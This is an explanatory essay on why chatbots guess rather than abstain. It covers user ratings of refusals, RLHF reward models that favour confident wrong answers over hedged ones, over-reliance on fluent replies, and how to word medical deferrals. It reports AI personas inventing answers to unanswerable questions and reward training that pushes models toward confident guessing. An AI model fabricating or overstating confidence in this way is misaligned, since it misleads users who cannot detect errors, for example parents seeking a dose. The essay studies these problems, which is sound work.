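Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave 599 US adults 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies the researchers had prepared in advance. One group saw equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and no refusals. For the other four groups, either 2 or 4 of the 18 replies were refusals ("I'm unable to answer that question"). Two of these groups also saw a short reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

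These are the average satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 5. The first two are estimates from the published averages.

| Reply | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 3.8 |
| Wrong answer | About 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |

Participants partly recognized the wrong answers, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, but still preferred them to no answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an unexplained refusal earns 0, a wrong answer earns about 0.7 based on these ratings. The error penalty is then negative, so a model trained to maximize such ratings should always guess. If the 0-point baseline is instead a rare refusal with a reason, a wrong answer still earns about 0.6.

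The refusals didn't lower participants' ratings of the other replies. The group with two explained refusals rated its 18 replies 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 in the group with none, and the low ratings of the two refusals account for the whole difference. Refusing sometimes didn't make the system seem more reliable either, since participants rated its other answers no more accurate.

Nobody acted on these answers. A parent who later discovered that a dose was wrong would presumably rate the answer much lower, but people can rate a chatbot's reply long before they find out it was wrong.

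### How ratings reach the model

Many developers train models on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example replies. Human raters then compare replies to the same prompt, and the developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce higher-scoring replies while staying close to its earlier behaviour.

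Reward models commonly treat the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose raters choose a fluent wrong answer over "I don't know" in three comparisons out of four. The wrong answer's score then ends up about 1.1 higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and the last stage teaches the model to guess on similar questions. An explicit reward for abstaining would have to outweigh that difference.

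*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets of human preferences between model answers and concluded that raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. One possible reason is that hedged answers are more often wrong, so raters who mark them down may partly be marking down errors. When the same researchers had nine models from 2023 answer multiple-choice questions, the confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%.

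*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity for reward models by keeping the answer the same and adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models in the test preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one also fell, by an average of 22.6%. Every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) likewise favoured replies that stated high confidence.

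A one-line abstention may also be rated lower because it is short and unstructured. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that stand in for human raters favored longer replies 60.1% of the time and structured ones, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. The researchers traced such preferences partly to imbalances in the training data.

Developers can correct some of this bias without collecting new ratings. Fein and colleagues compared the reward models' internal activations on hedged and direct answers, then removed the difference. This reduced the bias in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. The corrected models also tended to favour directness on questions they could answer and hedging on questions they got wrong. However, the researchers tested hedged answers, not full abstentions, and didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so it is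 unknown how much more often such a chatbot would abstain.

### What people rely on

An early experiment on medical questions, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and others, 2024), tested answers that opened by expressing doubt in the first person. According to Nahar and colleagues, such phrases lowered users' confidence in the model and their reliance on it. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, cite the same experiment as evidence that hedging can reduce over-reliance and improve accuracy. Without a hedge, readers have to judge from the text itself, and Steyvers and colleagues (2025) describe a gap between a model's own confidence and what readers infer from fluent or longer answers.

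Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and also when it was a plain statement with no sign of confidence or doubt. They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. Given an ordinary prompt, the nine models from 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers, so users normally saw plain statements.

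In a second experiment, new participants played 50 rounds with feedback. They earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored zero for looking it up. In one version, the chatbot worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Participants scored lower in those rounds, and their scores stayed lower even after the wording matched the chatbot's accuracy again. So a few confident errors may make people worse at using accurate hedges later. However, each version had only 25 participants, and looking up a capital is much easier than getting a medical appointment.

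Hedging can also do harm when it falls on correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a system hedged 42 statements according to its own uncertainty, and 29 of them were wrong. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong statements and from 87% to 49% for the 13 correct ones. With so few cases, the comparison is only suggestive, but hedging a correct statement seems able to do more harm than hedging a wrong one does good.

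### Clarifying questions and checking

Asking for missing details looks like a way to be careful without disappointing the user. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each person made three decisions with a chatbot, and half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each response. Two of the three responses broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week.

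| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who answered the chatbot's questions were more satisfied, but they checked less. Their acceptance of correct and faulty responses rose by similar amounts (15 and 13 percentage points), so they weren't better at telling the two apart. They were more likely to accept an error on a subject the chatbot had asked about (60%) than on one it hadn't (43%). A parent who has just typed in a child's weight may similarly assume the dose that follows is right.

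Clarifying questions can still be a good idea, because the researchers planted the errors in advance, whereas in real use knowing the child's weight should make the dose more accurate. But the experiment suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a question made the user safer. A chatbot could counter the effect by repeating the weight and the calculation next to the dose, so that the parent can check both.

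### Whether users would leave

The commercial objection is that people will abandon a chatbot that often admits ignorance. Wei Xing raised it in The Conversation in September 2025, soon after OpenAI's preprint appeared, predicting that users would probably leave quickly if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Live Science reprinted the article as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*.

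The article calls 30% a conservative estimate, based on the preprint's analysis of uncertain facts in training data. But the share of facts a model hasn't learned is different from the share of requests it would have to decline. A stranger's birthday may be missing from its training data, but the model doesn't need such facts to shorten an email. The rate of declined requests in ordinary use could be much lower than 30%, though it would be higher for a service that mostly gets obscure questions.

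Nahar and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence against the prediction. After the 18 questions, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it again. Two of the five groups had seen the system refuse 22% of their questions. People disliked the refusals, but the five groups' average ratings of the system did not differ detectably.

The exception was participants with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the systems that did. They were also worse than other participants at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A developer who removed abstentions to please these users would give more wrong answers to people who are less able to spot them.

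Still, stating an intention at the end of a 17-minute paid study is very different from returning to a product. Karnatak and colleagues recorded actual use. Their tool, AVA, answers questions from World Bank reports, and replies "I don't know" with a reason and suggestions when the reports don't support an answer. More than 2,200 people registered for the five-month study, mostly policy and development professionals from outside the Bank. AVA abstained on 40 to 70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports, and on less than 10% after the library grew to over 4,000 reports in July 2025.

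About 27% of users came back at least once, which the researchers consider comparable to or better than the norm for productivity apps. That figure covers both periods, so it can't show whether the early abstentions drove people away. Comparing people who joined before and after the library grew would be more informative, although the larger library also gave later users more and probably better answers. AVA's history shows that a developer can sometimes reduce abstentions by adding documents instead of letting the model guess.

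Most of the 20 users the researchers interviewed liked the abstentions. One said AVA was credible because it did not make things up, and another took "I don't know" as a sign of gaps in the research. Two disagreed, including one who said of repeated abstentions, "I'm just going to go and use Google." The interviews probably underrepresent that view, since people who had given up on AVA had less reason to take part.

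Defenders of deferral can reply that users' tolerance for it depends on the stakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer cautious answers in safety-critical fields but dislike them in casual conversation. AVA's reception fits this, because its users have to defend their figures to colleagues. But they also had page-level citations and already trusted the World Bank, and neither study varied the stakes for the same users. The reply is plausible for a hospital's tool, where the buyer bears some of the consequences of errors, but weaker for a free chatbot, whose users can switch in seconds to one that defers less.

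### When there is no doctor to ask

A more serious objection is that some people can't act on a deferral. "See a doctor" is little use to someone who lives far from a clinic, can't pay for a visit or can't take time off work. That person may end up with no advice or turn to a source worse than the chatbot.

Suppose 100 babysitters ask for a child's dose and the chatbot's best guess is right 85% of the time. If it answers, 15 children get a wrong dose. Suppose also that if it defers, every babysitter who reaches a clinician gets the right dose, and the rest find a dose elsewhere that is wrong 30% of the time. Deferring then leads to fewer wrong doses only if more than half of the babysitters reach a clinician. If the chatbot's guesses were wrong 40% of the time, deferring would be safer even if no babysitter reached one. The risk of deferring therefore varies between users, and a chatbot usually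 can't tell who has a doctor nearby.

However, a wrong answer may also do the most damage where doctors are scarce, since nobody else may catch it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with ASHAs, India's community health workers. In scenarios where the right course was unclear or contested, overall trust in the advice was 73.8%, and the workers followed correct advice only about 24 percentage points more often than incorrect advice. Over-reliance reached 100% with one version, ASHA-Friend-Bot.

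The main argument for deferring is that users can't easily detect a fluent wrong answer. In a pilot for the study of clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people a response that contradicted one of its own sources, and only one identified the error. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI personas made up answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions people asked them, and users accepted more than half of the invented answers. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of health advice from five popular chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

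A parent who gets a deferral knows that they still need to find the dose, but a fluent wrong answer gives them no reason to keep looking. This seems a good reason to defer when the evidence is limited, but not to say only "see a doctor". A partial answer with the per-kilogram dosing rule and the warning signs gives the parent something to act on if the referral fails.

### How to word a deferral

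Giving a reason for refusing is the best-supported improvement, though it clearly helped only when refusals were rare. Nahar and colleagues found no difference between the two reasons they tested, so users may care more about getting an explanation than about which one they get. The reasons didn't improve ratings of the system as a whole. Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wester and others, in which people found brief refusals without further information particularly frustrating and responded better to refusals that informed or redirected them.

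AVA's users asked for similar things. One found a bare "I don't know" rude and preferred "do you mean?". Another wanted help narrowing the search by year or region, and several wanted AVA to point them to other sources. Another suggestion was "I am still learning about this", which is friendlier but would be a poor choice in medicine. A parent wouldn't learn from it what is missing or whom to call, and might think the chatbot will soon know the dose.

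These findings are mostly about what people like, and the study of clarifying questions shows that people can be more satisfied while checking less. None of these experiments tracked whether users then contacted a pharmacist or doctor, and none compared a full abstention with a hedged answer to the same question, a choice that often arises for medical chatbots. The nearest evidence from clinicians is the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which some participants seem to have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that a condition was absent.

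Researchers could test this directly by giving parents a simulated case of a child with a fever and randomly showing them a hedged dose, a bare "I don't know", or a deferral that points out the child's weight is missing and offers a nurse line. They would then record how much syrup each parent measured out and whether the parent called the nurse first. They could also ask parents how satisfied they were, but should expect the hedged dose to rate well even if it leads to more overdoses.
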